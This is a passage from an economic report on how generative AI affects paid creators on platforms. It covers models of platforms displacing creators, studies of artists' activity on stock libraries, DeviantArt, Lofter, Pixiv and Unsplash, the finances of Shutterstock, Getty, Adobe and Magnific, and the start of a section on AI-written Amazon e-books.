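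The assumption that the platform controls prices is harder to drop. In this model, the platform displaces creators by pricing their work above AI output, which a stock library can do. Authors on Amazon and app developers set their own prices, so a platform would have to use its commission or search rankings instead. Even a stock library can't use prices this way if subscribers can spend the same monthly quota on either kind of image.

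### Many creators instead of two

With only two creators, either can shut down the AI business by leaving. Almost nobody can do that on a platform with hundreds of millions of images, because removing one photographer's pictures does not noticeably change what the generator can do. The photographer also loses her own income. Departures would threaten the AI business only if many artists left together, or if an artist who left owned a large collection that the platform could not replace.

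In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) study this problem with any number of creators. Each creator decides how good her work should be and whether to share it with the platform's AI. Sharing makes the AI a stronger competitor for users' attention, but it also earns her part of the AI revenue that the platform sets aside for creators. They show that a creator should share all her work if the platform sets aside more than a threshold fraction of that revenue, and none if it sets aside less. The threshold equals her portion of all the human work on the platform when nobody else shares, and it falls as others begin to share.

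Large creators therefore require the platform to set aside a larger share of the AI revenue. A creator who supplies half of the content would refuse unless that share were more than half, while one who supplies a tenth would accept anything over 10%, partly because the AI will take most of its traffic from other creators.

Small creators can undercut each other in this way. Imagine ten equal creators who split a platform's traffic, each getting 10% of the revenue. The platform offers 11% of its AI revenue to those who share. The first creator to share gains slightly, since her revenue from direct traffic falls to about 9.1% of the total but she receives another 1% from the AI. Her decision lowers the threshold for the other nine, giving them even more reason to share. If an AI trained on everyone's work draws as much traffic as all ten creators together, each of them ends up with about 5.6%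 of the revenue. Sharing is each creator's best choice, but all ten would have been better off if none had shared, which is why Keinan and Ben-Porat compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. These figures hold the amount of content and traffic constant, although creators and users would probably adjust both.

The creators in Luo and colleagues' model do better because the AI attracts people who used to buy nothing, the platform gives creators 40% of the AI revenue instead of 11%, and the two creators are assumed to coordinate when both would gain from it. Small creators on a real platform could lose their sales and receive little in return. A model of two creators cannot show whether small creators would need collective bargaining to avoid this.

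### When the platform still needs new human work

Human work is harder to replace if the AI needs a continuing supply of it. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2025), in *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, model a platform that must meet a certain demand for content in each subject and can buy the content from people or generate it with AI. The AI can produce more when the platform buys more human work, but with diminishing returns. Suppose a platform needs 100 pictures, and the AI can turn *x* human pictures into 4.5 × √*x* new ones. The platform buys 64, and the AI supplies the other 36. If the AI became twice as productive, the platform would still buy about 42.

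Under these conditions no subject loses all its human creators. In some subjects the platform may buy more human work than its users want, because that work is useful for training AI in other subjects, as pictures are for video generators. Ai and colleagues also find that buying through a data broker leaves both the platform and society worse off, because creators can tell from a large advance contract how much the buyers value their work.

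The guarantee that some human work survives depends on the assumption that the AI can't produce anything without newly bought material. That assumption doesn't fit a stock library with half a billion images, which can train on what it already has. Even where the guarantee holds, a drop from 100 pictures to 42 is a large loss for the people who made the other 58.

The platform may also want to limit AI for reasons unrelated to training data. *Generative artificial intelligence, content creation, and platforms* (Katsamakas and Sánchez Cartas, 2024) models a platform that offers consumers human and AI content and also sells tools to outside developers. In the model, the platform has an incentive to moderate its use of AI. Even so, AI raises prices, reduces the number of creators and the amount they produce, and leaves consumers worse off. These effects are smaller in markets with strong competition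 or high costs of entry.

Chaimanowong examines a platform that cannot tell AI-made listings from human work. Creators can make something original at a cost or generate something for free, with little control over what the generator produces. Many choose the generator, which leaves too many items on popular subjects and too few on niche ones. Each item earns less in a crowded subject, and the platform also loses because users find less of what they like. Paying some creators extra can then increase original work and raise the platform's profit.

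Pay has the opposite effect in Luo and colleagues' model, where the platform pays a creator for letting it keep her data, whether or not anyone buys her pictures. Chaimanowong's payments depend on what creators post, so they reward new work that users want. A law that requires platforms to pay creators could have either effect, depending on what the payment is for.

### Rival platforms

All the models of AI above have only one platform. Competition might make a platform treat sellers and buyers more carefully, since they could go elsewhere, but it can also push platforms into selling their own products when they would earn more by staying out.

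Li and colleagues reach this result with two identical platforms that sell their own products alongside those of independent sellers. Their model does not include AI or training data. Each buyer joins one platform and pays an access fee, which can be negative if the platform subsidises buyers. A new buyer is worth more than this fee because she attracts more sellers, who pay commission. Each platform therefore adds its own products to win buyers from the other. Because both do this, neither gains buyers, and both still pay for the products they added. In Hagiu and colleagues' model, by contrast, a single platform always gains from selling its own products, because they push sellers' prices down and increase the sales on which it earns commission.

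Displacing sellers reduces the platforms' losses in this contest. If their own products drive some sellers away, each new buyer brings in less commission, so the platforms have less reason to compete for buyers. They then add fewer products and charge buyers more. Both platforms earn more as a result, although neither sets out to remove its sellers in this model.

In Li and colleagues' model, the number of product categories that each platform adds is inversely proportional to a cost parameter. If AI halved that parameter, each platform would add twice as many categories and spend twice as much on them in total. This suggests that cheaper products might make competition between the platforms more expensive, at least until costs fall so far that the model's conditions for a stable outcome no longer hold.

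In this model, a ban on platforms' own products would help the platforms by ending the contest, and would also help the sellers those products had displaced. Buyers would lose if they valued the products highly relative to the products' cost, no matter how many sellers had been driven out. Generative AI lowers that cost, so a ban becomes more likely to hurt buyers if they like the AI's output as much as what it replaces.

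## What happened to artists when image platforms brought in AI?

Economic models can show when a platform would profit from replacing its artists, but they don't measure how many sales artists have lost. The best measurement from a working marketplace comes from Goldberg and Lam's study of a stock-image library, which covers competition from AI-made listings. No comparable measurement seems to exist for a stock library's own image generator. The closest evidence comes from art-sharing sites that launched their own generators, but artists mostly use those sites to show their work and earn money from it indirectly.

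### One library admits AI images

The library announced in December 2022 that it would accept labelled AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Goldberg and Lam divided the site into 1,841 small markets, each made up of the images returned by a narrow search such as "road rage". The 395 markets where the search term was a brand, such as Starbucks or Chanel, served as the comparison group because AI images stayed banned there. The data cover 3.3 million images by about 62,000 artists.

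Goldberg presented a revised version of the study in May 2026. These are the estimated changes in the markets open to AI, relative to the branded ones, once the policy was in force:

| | May 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
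| Sales of all images | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

An artist counts as active in a month if she uploads something. The 2025 figures are higher than those in the paper's introduction and in Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, a Stanford article about the study, which put the rise in images at 78% and the rise in sales at 39%. Those numbers are regression coefficients on a log scale, so a coefficient of 0.39 means that sales grew by about 48% (e^0.39 ≈ 1.48).

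In both versions, artists working without AI lost about three in ten sales. The versions differ on how much the market grew, and therefore on what share of AI sales replaced other artists' sales. In a market that would have had 100 sales without AI, the 2026 estimates imply 182 sales, of which 72 are images made without AI and 110 are AI images. The other artists lost 28 sales, so about a quarter of the AI sales replaced theirs and the rest were additional sales for the library. The 2025 estimates imply 80 AI sales and a loss of 32 for the other artists, so two-fifths of the AI sales replaced theirs.

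The growth figure is uncertain because Goldberg and Lam could see only whether an image had ever sold, not when or how often. In 2025 they assumed that every image that sold did so in the month it was uploaded. When they instead spread the sales over later months, using the delays seen in a smaller sample, the rise in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%, while sales of images made without AI still fell by 34%. By that estimate, over 70% of AI sales replaced other artists' sales. The evidence that artists working without AI lost sales is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the library gained them.

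That loss is not the same as a fall in income. A picture that sold a thousand times counts once, and a sale today of a picture from 2019 counts towards 2019, so the estimate would leave out income a photographer lost when older pictures stopped selling. Part of the 28% comes from artists uploading 15% fewer pictures.

The comparison group is also unusual. Before the change, buyers had bought 82% of new images in the branded markets and only 24% in the others. The two groups had followed similar trends but clearly sold different kinds of goods. Some of the loss that the study attributes to AI-made listings may be due to outside generators, which threaten branded pictures less, or to the library's own AI image tools.

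### Which artists on the library lost most

Goldberg and Lam also split the markets by subject and by size. The 2025 estimates convert to these changes:

| Market | All new images | New images without AI | All sales | Sales without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly pictures of people | +145% | −17% | +59% | −32% |
| Other subjects | +87% | −23% | +33% | −31% |
| Small (up to 374 images) | +163% | −13% | +63% | −23% |
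| Large (more than 374 images) | +85% | −25% | +35% | −38% |

The library requires a signed release for any picture that shows a recognisable person. A photographer who hired a model can easily supply one, which may explain why artists who photograph people were less likely to stop uploading. Their sales still fell as much as other artists' sales.

Artists working without AI lost a smaller share of their sales in small niche markets than in large ones, partly because those in small markets kept uploading. A new picture's chance of selling fell by 7 percentage points in small markets and by 4 in large ones. Obscure subjects therefore still gave artists some protection in 2023, but less than it appears from sales alone. Goldberg and Lam warn that small markets are particularly at risk, because production there shifted furthest towards AI.

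In both versions of the study, the predicted quality of the remaining non-AI pictures rose slightly, which suggests that the artists who stopped were weaker. However, in the 2025 version, sales of those pictures also became more concentrated. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which runs from near 0 when many sellers share a market to 10,000 when one has all of it, rose by about 540 points from an average of 1,400. So some of the artists who left had substantial sales.

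The benefit to buyers is less clear. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam reported more variety after AI images arrived. In 2026 Goldberg reported that the AI images were concentrated in a narrow range of looks, which limits their value, and that the other artists had moved into niches.

### DeviantArt sells its own generated images

On November 11, 2022, DeviantArt, one of the largest art-sharing sites, launched an image generator called DreamUp. It ran on Stable Diffusion, an outside model, and cost users less than ten cents per prompt. According to DeviantArt's *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp*, users could post the results on the site with an automatic AI label. Artists discovered at the same time that DeviantArt had opted all their work into AI training by default. After protests, the site reversed the default two days later.

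Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 craft artists, who make things an image generator cannot produce, such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork. None of them used AI, and all had appeared in the site's daily selection of good work before 2021. After the site introduced AI, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works a month than expected from the comparison with craft artists. Other estimates of the fall ranged from 10% to 19%, and one of these was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Some artists had deleted their accounts before Lin collected the data, so the true fall may be larger.

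About 1,470 of these artists also had professional Instagram accounts. The digital artists among them posted only 6% less on Instagram, which could easily be chance, while their DeviantArt posts fell by 24%. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 had all become publicly available in the previous four months. If those tools had discouraged people from making art, these artists' Instagram posts should have fallen too. The cause was therefore probably something DeviantArt did, but Lin's data cannot separate the effect of the generator from that of the training default, because DeviantArt introduced both on the same day.

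Views and downloads per work did not fall measurably, though the estimates are imprecise, especially for downloads. In one calculation, the number of people who marked a work as a favourite fell by 22%, which Lin attributes to a few extremely popular pictures. In slides on the same research, Lin (2025) judged that "fear of future competition or anger" explains the fall in posting better than lost attention does.

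### Lofter launches a generator and Graffiti Kingdom bans AI art

Lofter, a Chinese site for art and fan fiction, launched a tool in March 2023 that made profile pictures from text. Its artists objected, and Lofter took the tool offline within days. Another Chinese site, Graffiti Kingdom, had banned AI-generated art in February 2023. Huang, Fu and Ghose (2026) studied what artists did after each decision in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*.

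Artists' activity on Lofter fell by more than 15% and stayed lower for at least six months, according to the Marketing Science Institute's research summary *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026). Activity on Graffiti Kingdom rose, even though the site no longer accepted AI pictures, but returned to normal after about two months.

Huang, Fu and Ghose had no unaffected group to observe during the same period, so they compared artists at the same stage of their time on a site. For example, they compared artists who had been on Lofter for eight months when the tool appeared with artists who had reached their eighth month before it existed. This controls for newcomers' usual tendency to post less as they lose interest, but not for other events of spring 2023, when outside generators were also improving.

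The long decline on Lofter must have some other cause, because a tool that lasted a few days cannot have taken many commissions. Only 7% of the complaints the researchers analysed were about how the tool worked. The rest were about being replaced, poor quality and copyright. Not all of the decline is protest, since an artist who expects AI to take her customers may have sound business reasons to put less work into a site. The most popular artists cut back the most, as did those who also posted on other sites and so had somewhere else to go.

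### How far these sites resemble a marketplace

Every upload to a stock library is for sale. DeviantArt's artists can sell high-resolution downloads, character designs, commissions and subscriptions, but most of the work there is free to view, and much of it serves as advertising. The studies count posts, which doesn't show whether artists lost income. An artist who posts 21% less may have lost none, or may have lost clients who would have found her there.

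Artists also lose less by protesting on an art-sharing site than on a stock library. An illustrator who stops posting on DeviantArt can still find clients through Instagram, while a photographer who stops uploading to a stock library gives up future royalties. A stock library that launched the same generator might therefore see fewer artists withdraw, but the generator could take more sales from them, because the library's customers come to buy finished pictures. On Adobe Stock, customers can spend the same quota on generated pictures. Lofter's tool made only profile pictures, so it could have replaced little of its artists' work.

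### Pixiv and a generator from outside

AI tools from outside a platform can also change what is posted there. On October 3, 2022, the American company Anlatan added an image generator to its NovelAI writing service, with subscriptions from $10 a month. The generator was unusually good at the anime and manga styles that dominate Pixiv. By November, AI pictures made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics, where characters have to look the same throughout.

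In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators*, Kim, Jin and Lee used this gap to compare about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. Over the six months to March 2023, illustrators uploaded 10.1% less than expected from the comparison with comic artists. Illustrators whose posts mostly linked to shops or paid subscriptions cut back by 14.3%, and the others by 9.4%.

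Kim, Jin and Lee found a clear loss of attention, whereas Lin did not. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they want to keep, and after the launch, bookmarks per illustration fell about 30% relative to comics. The loss was greatest for franchises that attracted the most AI pictures. When a franchise's monthly number of AI pictures was higher by a tenth of its earlier illustration output, each illustration got about 11% fewer bookmarks. Uploads were only about 1.4% lower, which could be chance. Bookmarks don't measure sales, but artists on Pixiv earn money by turning viewers into subscribers and clients, so the loss probably reduced some artists' income.

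Most of the competition came from newcomers. Fewer than 0.5% of established artists switched mainly to AI, while illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90% of AI pictures. These newcomers uploaded 15 pictures a month on average, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. Lin found that 11% of the DeviantArt artists used AI, but counted anyone who had labelled a single work as AI-made. Kim, Jin and Lee counted only artists who used AI for more than half of their later posts. Neither method identifies artists who used AI only for a rough sketch.

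Kim, Jin and Lee had data on the whole site, so they could also look beyond its most prominent artists. The most productive 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the less productive half increased theirs by 7%. Kim, Jin and Lee argue that studies of featured artists, such as Lin's, therefore overstate the effect on artists in general. But comic artists also faced some AI competition, which would make the estimated gap between them and illustrators too small. Comics were protected because the 2022 generator struggled to keep a character consistent, which newer models do much more reliably.

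### Unsplash gives pictures away for training

A case at Unsplash separates objections to AI training from competition with AI, because it happened before good image generators arrived. Unsplash is a stock-photo site where photographers let anyone use nearly all the pictures for free. In August 2020 it released data on 25,000 of its nature photographs for anyone to use, including companies training commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not.

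The photographers in the dataset left Unsplash at a higher rate, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% less per month. Their Instagram activity did not change. Unsplash had chosen the pictures from nature photographs featured by its editors, without ranking them by popularity or age, so the selection within that group was close to arbitrary. This makes it less likely that the result arose because the chosen photographers were about to slow down anyway.

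Unsplash did not pay these photographers, so they had no sales there to lose. Some presumably objected to companies profiting from work they had given away. But Peukert and colleagues also found signs of economic worry. Photographers with professional equipment cut back more, as did those with more popular pictures. The effect grew once the public learned what newer AI models could do. Photographers with several pictures in the dataset reacted almost twice as strongly as those with one.

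### Falling sales or protest?

In all of these cases, established artists uploaded less after AI came in, by about 10% to 40%. The studies differ on which artists reacted most. Popular artists did on Lofter and Unsplash, and the most productive did on Pixiv. Lin found little difference between more and less successful artists on DeviantArt, and on the stock library mostly the weaker artists stopped. One possible reason is that successful photographers on a stock library have royalties to protect, while successful artists on a free site can take their audience elsewhere.

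On DeviantArt, Unsplash and Lofter, where the sites themselves acted, artists' reaction looks mostly like protest or fear. Artists on DeviantArt and Unsplash kept posting to Instagram as usual, and activity on Lofter stayed low after the tool was gone. Pixiv artists, by contrast, were losing viewers to AI pictures and had a commercial reason to cut back. Pixiv had not launched a generator for them to protest against, though some may have resented it for accepting AI posts.

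The number of active artists working without AI seems to have fallen on the stock library both before and after it officially opened to AI images. In the 2025 version of the study, the number fell by 16%, relative to the branded markets, in the six months between the announcement and the new policy. It was down 22% after the policy took effect, so almost three-quarters of the fall came before the opening. Some of the artists who stopped early may have been protesting, and others may have seen no point in adding pictures to a market that was about to fill up. Outside generators may also have driven some away.

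Sales of images made without AI were down 13% in the six months after the announcement, about as much as uploads, as one would expect if artists were only offering fewer images. After the policy took effect, uploads were down 20% but sales were down 32%, so most of the additional loss came from buyers buying fewer of the images that artists were still making.

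## Have stock-image companies turned from libraries into generators?

Goldberg and Lam measured what happens when artists on a stock library start selling AI images. Company accounts can't isolate a cause in that way, but they show how much the libraries have changed. Freepik, Adobe, Shutterstock and Getty Images all now sell AI-generated output. Freepik has gone furthest and dropped its name in 2026. Shutterstock and Getty still earn most of their money by licensing pictures, and both had a very bad 2026.

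### Freepik becomes Magnific

Freepik started in Málaga, Spain, in 2010 as a search engine for graphics. It later began making some of its own, so it was already a dual-role platform before it had any AI. In 2024 it bought Magnific, a tool that enlarges a picture and adds detail that was not in the original, and on April 28, 2026 the company renamed itself Magnific. Subscribers now get image, video and voice generators along with more than 250 million stock items.

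Many of the generators that stock-image companies offer belong to other companies. Magnific says its customers can choose among models such as Flux, Kling, and Google's Nano Banana and Veo. Magnific adds editing tools and a shared workspace. It can therefore compete with its own contributors (the artists who supply its library) without having trained the leading image models.

Tech.eu's *Freepik rebrands as Magnific, unifying its AI creative stack* puts the company's annual recurring revenue (what its current subscriptions would bring in over a year) at $200 million. Magnific's own announcement gives $230 million. It also lists 290 business customers, compared with Tech.eu's 250, so the company may have updated the announcement after the launch. Both sources report more than a million paying subscribers.

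On June 17, seven weeks after changing its name, Magnific announced that it would cut at least 30% of its 350 staff in Spain, or about 105 people. Its chief executive, Joaquín Cuenca, had argued at the relaunch that AI would make creative workers more powerful. *Magnific, Internal restructuring in Spain* (2026), a factsheet from Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large job cuts, links the cuts to the company's shift from a stock library to image and video generation.

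The announcement does not mention how contributors to the stock library are paid. Customers now use one account for stock pictures and generators, so the effect on contributors depends on how Magnific divides its income. If contributors are paid per download, they earn nothing when a subscriber generates a picture instead of downloading one, although the subscriber pays Magnific as much as before. If they receive a fixed share of all subscription income, they gain whenever the generators attract new customers. Magnific seems to be attracting people who may never have bought stock pictures, since 72% of the creators who join describe themselves as beginners.

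### Firefly and the Adobe Stock bonus

Unlike Magnific, Adobe trained its generator partly on its own sellers' work. The rest of the training data for the first commercial Firefly was openly licensed work and older work whose copyright had expired, and Adobe promotes Firefly's images as safe for businesses to use. Adobe holds that the contract artists sign to sell on Adobe Stock already permits this training. On that view, Adobe owes them nothing for the training and pays the yearly bonus voluntarily.

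Adobe's 2026 bonus, its fourth, covers only works that the company considered for training between June 3, 2025 and June 2, 2026. Adobe does not explain how it weighs the number of works against the number of licences sold, or say how much it paid in total.

According to Adobe (2024), the 2024 bonus counted only photographs and illustrations approved in the previous year, but it counted videos of any age because they were new to the scheme. A photographer with 3,000 pictures approved before June 2023 and none since would have received no bonus that year, even if Firefly had been trained on all 3,000. The first bonus, in 2023, presumably covered the older pictures, but the artist earns no further bonus from them while Adobe continues to benefit.

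Because the bonus depends on licences, it also protects artists poorly against displacement. If buyers switch from an artist's pictures to Firefly's, her royalties fall and her next bonus probably falls too. The payment in Luo and colleagues' model does not fall in this way.

Adobe does not publish typical bonus amounts. Artists normally need a balance of $25 before they can withdraw money, but for three months after the 2026 bonus, Adobe lowered the minimum to $1 for everyone who received one. Adobe would have had little reason to do this if most recipients were owed large sums.

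AI-made pictures also qualify for the bonus. An artist can generate a picture with Firefly, upload it without a watermark and in line with Adobe's rules on AI content, sell licences to it, and collect a bonus if Adobe considers it for training the next version of Firefly. Adobe forbids titles that suggest an AI picture shows a newsworthy event, and it screens for uploads that misuse other artists' names. By September 2024 it had tripled its moderation team to handle what it called a "massive increase in weekly submissions", and its checks had resulted in more than 100,000 items being removed or reclassified.

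Adobe reported at the same time that contributors' earnings were at a record, and attributed this to growth in new contributors, uploads and licences. This may well be true of total earnings, but if the number of contributors and pictures grew faster than that total, the average contributor earned less. The claim is also more than two years old.

### Shutterstock sells data to its competitors

Shutterstock launched an image generator in January 2023, using OpenAI technology. By late 2025, its unlimited subscriptions included AI image, video and audio generators (Shutterstock, 2025). The company also sells training data (pictures paired with descriptions of what they show) to customers including OpenAI and Meta. In 2022 it set up a Contributor Fund to share this income with the artists whose work the datasets contain.

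CEPIC's *The Silent Collapse* (2025), an analysis published by a trade association for picture agencies, puts Shutterstock's AI licensing income at $104 million, but dates the figure to 2023 in one place and 2024 in another. Shutterstock expected $250 million by 2027. The author, photo-industry consultant Paul Melcher, questioned this forecast because the companies that buy the data build generators that compete with the library, and a company that has trained its model may not need to buy the same pictures again.

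Shutterstock's accounts since then support his caution. It reports its library business as "Content" and its data sales under "Data, Distribution, and Services". The latter category also includes other activities, so the second column below is larger than Shutterstock's income from AI companies. The figures come from Shutterstock's results for the full year 2025 (Shutterstock, 2026) and the second quarter of 2026 (Shutterstock, 2026), and from secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), a summary of its latest filing. Revenue for the third quarter of 2025 is calculated by subtracting the other quarters from the annual totals.

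| Quarter | Content revenue | Data, distribution and services | Subscribers | Paid downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $194.4m | $65.7m | 1,060,000 | 111.7m |
| Q4 2025 | $189.6m | $30.7m | 1,032,000 | 107.9m |
| Q1 2026 | $178.1m | $21.0m | 993,000 | 104.1m |
| Q2 2026 | $165.7m | $56.1m | 951,000 | 98.7m |
| Q3 2026 | $158.1m | $15.8m | 890,000 | 90.9m |

Shutterstock's content revenue grew by 4% in 2025, but only because the company had bought Envato, another library, in July 2024. In the last quarter of 2025, when both years' figures included Envato in full, content revenue was down 11% on a year earlier. The year-on-year decline grew to 12%, 17% and 19% over the next three quarters.

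For a while, data sales made up for some of this. Data and services revenue grew by 16% in 2025, to $203.3 million, helping Shutterstock report record total revenue. In the first nine months of 2026 it fell 46%, to $93 million from about $173 million a year earlier. Shutterstock records the income when it delivers the data, so a single quarter can be misleading, as with the jump in the second quarter of 2026, but a fall over nine months is harder to explain by timing. In the third quarter, data and services accounted for more of the drop in total revenue than the library did.

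AI companies may still be buying pictures from other suppliers, or Shutterstock may have sold them most of what they wanted in earlier deals. Either way, the $250 million target now looks remote, because the whole category is on course to bring in about half that in 2026.

### Getty's generator and its news pictures

Getty Images owns the premium Getty Images library, the cheaper iStock and the free site Unsplash. It launched an image generator with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2023. Getty Images (2025) described a model trained only on licensed creative pictures, which Getty offers to companies worried about copyright. Getty also began selling iStock subscriptions that combine the library with AI tools for altering its pictures.

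Creative pictures are the kind advertisers use, such as a family at breakfast. Editorial pictures show real events, such as a football match or a summit. Getty Images (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its creative revenue fell by 2.6% to $127.4 million and its editorial revenue rose by 9.2% to $96.5 million. Editorial went from 38% to 42% of the company's revenue in a year. Total revenue fell by 2.5%, but only because a small third category, "other", dropped from $15.7 million to $5.2 million.

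This is the pattern one would expect if AI were taking buyers, because nobody can generate a true picture of yesterday's match, but it is weak evidence. Webull's summary of Getty's results call links the growth in editorial to major global events, which come and go. Getty's creative revenue had already fallen by 4.5% in 2024, so its decline, unlike Shutterstock's, has not been getting steeper. Getty sells more to large companies on annual contracts, and these customers may be slower to leave.

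Getty's managers blamed AI for part of the trouble, though mostly for an indirect effect. According to CFi.CN's *GETY二季度业绩大失预期 AI搜索颠覆与并购成本双重打击* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, they complained that generative AI had sharply cut traffic from search engines, making it harder for iStock to find new customers. They also said that advertising agencies are merging and losing work as clients make more of their own material, a trend that AI has accelerated. CEPIC gives an example from France, where a photographer lost a €15,000 campaign to an agency that offered to make all of it with AI.

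When stock-image platforms lose search traffic, they are themselves being bypassed. A small business that would once have searched online for "free picture of a bakery" and landed on iStock may now get what it needs without visiting the site. The photographer loses a sale here too, although iStock's own generator was not involved.

### The failed merger

In January 2025 Getty and Shutterstock agreed to combine in a $3.7 billion deal they called a merger of equals. They expected to save between $150 million and $200 million a year within three years. The US Department of Justice cleared the deal in April 2026, but Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proved to be an obstacle.

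The CMA's main concern in its February interim report was editorial pictures in the UK, where British news outlets might face higher prices and less choice. The regulator did not expect the merger to harm competition in the global market for stock content, according to a statement by Shutterstock (2026), which naturally stressed the good news. Although the merger would combine the two best-known libraries, this finding makes sense if buyers can also turn to Adobe, Magnific or an image generator.

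Dina (2026), in *Getty scraps $3.7bn Shutterstock merger over UK conditions*, reports that in May the CMA asked Shutterstock to sell its entire editorial business, including the celebrity photo agencies Backgrid and Splash. The merger contract did not oblige Getty to accept such a condition. Getty's board voted unanimously on June 30 to drop the deal, and Getty sent Shutterstock formal notice on July 7. Ray (2026), in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*, reports that Shutterstock's shares fell 30% in after-hours trading on the day of the vote.

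Getty had good commercial reasons to refuse a deal that excluded Shutterstock's editorial business. Getty's own editorial sales were growing, while revenue from Shutterstock's library was falling by a sixth a year. Such a deal would mainly have given Getty the part of Shutterstock most exposed to AI.

Both companies then struggled on their own. Shutterstock wrote down the value of past acquisitions by $173.7 million in the second quarter and $203.3 million in the third. On October 21 Getty filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection, which lets a company keep operating while it reduces its debts. The plan would remove over a third of Getty's roughly $1.46 billion of debt and cancel all existing shares (Rijo, 2026, *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*). The Getty family and the investment firm Koch Equity Development have promised up to $533 million and would own the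 whole company (Getty Images, 2026, *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment*). Getty expects to pay its contributors as normal. A court will consider the plan on December 14.

Getty's accounts don't support blaming its bankruptcy on AI, which made it harder for the company to grow out of its debts but did not create them. Getty still made $62.3 million in the second quarter before interest, tax and various one-off costs. In the same quarter it paid $110.9 million after losing a lawsuit over warrants, which are rights to buy shares, and its interest payments rose by $62.9 million, partly because of money it had borrowed for the merger.

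### Strength or necessity?

Of the four companies, Adobe is the most likely to have integrated from a position of strength. It trains its own models and can sell them to existing customers through Photoshop and its other programs. A fall in stock-image sales would hurt Adobe much less than it would hurt a company with little else to sell.

Magnific's revenue and subscriber numbers look like success, but the company explained the change in its announcement by saying "The market moved. The platform moved with it." This suggests its customers were already turning to AI. Magnific seems to have followed them early enough to keep or replace them.

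Shutterstock looks much more like a company under pressure. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, its subscribers fell by 16% and its paid downloads by 19%, so quarterly downloads per subscriber fell only slightly, from about 105 to 102. Most of the loss therefore came from people who left or never signed up. If customers had stayed and used Shutterstock's generator in place of artists' pictures, subscriptions would have held up while downloads per subscriber fell. Shutterstock itself has repeatedly blamed weak recruitment of new customers.

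This ratio might not show a switch to Shutterstock's generator if the company counts generated pictures as paid downloads. Even then, the generator would not explain why Shutterstock lost so many customers.

Some subscribers may have left for reasons unrelated to AI. Rival libraries compete for the same subscribers. Shutterstock also paid $35 million to settle a US government investigation into how it signed up subscribers and let them cancel, and any change that made cancelling easier would have led some to leave. In autumn 2024 it still reported no "material displacement" of its licensing by AI. Outside generators are a likely cause of the decline since then, because it was fast and happened while image generators improved a great deal, but company accounts don't show how much of the decline they caused.

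All this suggests that in 2026, artists on Shutterstock were probably more likely to lose sales because buyers had left than because buyers were using the company's own generator instead. The opposite may be true at Magnific, where the generator is now the main product.

### What training pays a contributor

Rough estimates are possible, but none of the four companies separates what contributors earn from training and from licences in its published results. Shutterstock's balance sheet, for example, has a single line for royalties owed to contributors, which stood at $98.3 million at the end of June 2026.

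In 2024, Shutterstock's library brought in about $755 million. Take the $104 million from AI licensing as belonging to that year, and suppose that contributors received a third of both amounts, close to the 33% that Adobe pays on photographs. Shutterstock's real shares may be quite different. Spread over its roughly 450 million images, this comes to:

| | Paid to contributors | Per picture, per year | Artist with 1,000 average pictures |
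|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | $252 million | 56 cents | $560 |
| Training data | $35 million | 8 cents | $77 |

Contributors as a group would have earned about seven dollars from licences for every dollar from training. Both per-picture amounts are somewhat too high because the library also contains video and music.

On the figures above, an artist with 1,000 average pictures would lose $106 a year in licence income and receive $77 for training, but artists differ widely. If most of Shutterstock's pictures have never sold, as in the library that Goldberg and Lam studied, and it pays for training at a flat rate per picture, a typical picture earns a few cents from training and nothing from licences. A hobbyist with a thousand unsold holiday photographs would then gain from the AI deals. A professional whose pictures sell well earns far more from licences, and a 19% fall in those sales would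 cost her more than she receives for training.

Adobe's bonus would favour the professional more, since it takes licences into account. Adobe also pays some artists lump sums for work it requests. For each picture it gives away free, it pays 4 credits to do so for a year or 10 credits to do so permanently. Adobe (2026) values a credit at one dollar when it pays for requested work. At that rate, the permanent payment equals the artist's share of about ten licences on the ten-photo monthly plan. Artists may not reveal the details of Adobe's requests, which makes this income hard to study from outside.

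Money from AI training was also falling as artists needed it more. In the first nine months of 2026, Shutterstock's library revenue was $95 million lower than in the same period of 2025, and its revenue from data and services was about $80 million lower.

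## What has AI done to authors, narrators and translators on Amazon?

Amazon sells over two thirds of the world's e-books, and most self-published American authors reach their readers through Kindle Direct Publishing. These authors compete with many AI-made listings from other authors, but Amazon, unlike the stock-image companies, does not appear to sell books that its own AI wrote. Amazon's AI mostly threatens the narrators and translators whom authors might have hired.

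### Three times as many new books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language e-books with Amazon's advanced search, which reports how many titles in a category came out in a given month. The total was steady at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Non-fiction grew fastest. Travel books had 9.1 times as many releases in their busiest month of 2025 as in their busiest month of 2022. The ratio was 5.3 for self-help, 3.1 for romance, and 1.3 for general literature and fiction.

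They then took 48,193 of these books at random and ran a 1,000-word preview of each through a detector from Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for recognising AI text. It found almost no AI text before 2023. The share of new books with AI text was 30% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and passed 60% during 2025. The previews don't show whether there is AI text later in a book, and the detector is not meant to catch an author who used a chatbot only for plot ideas.

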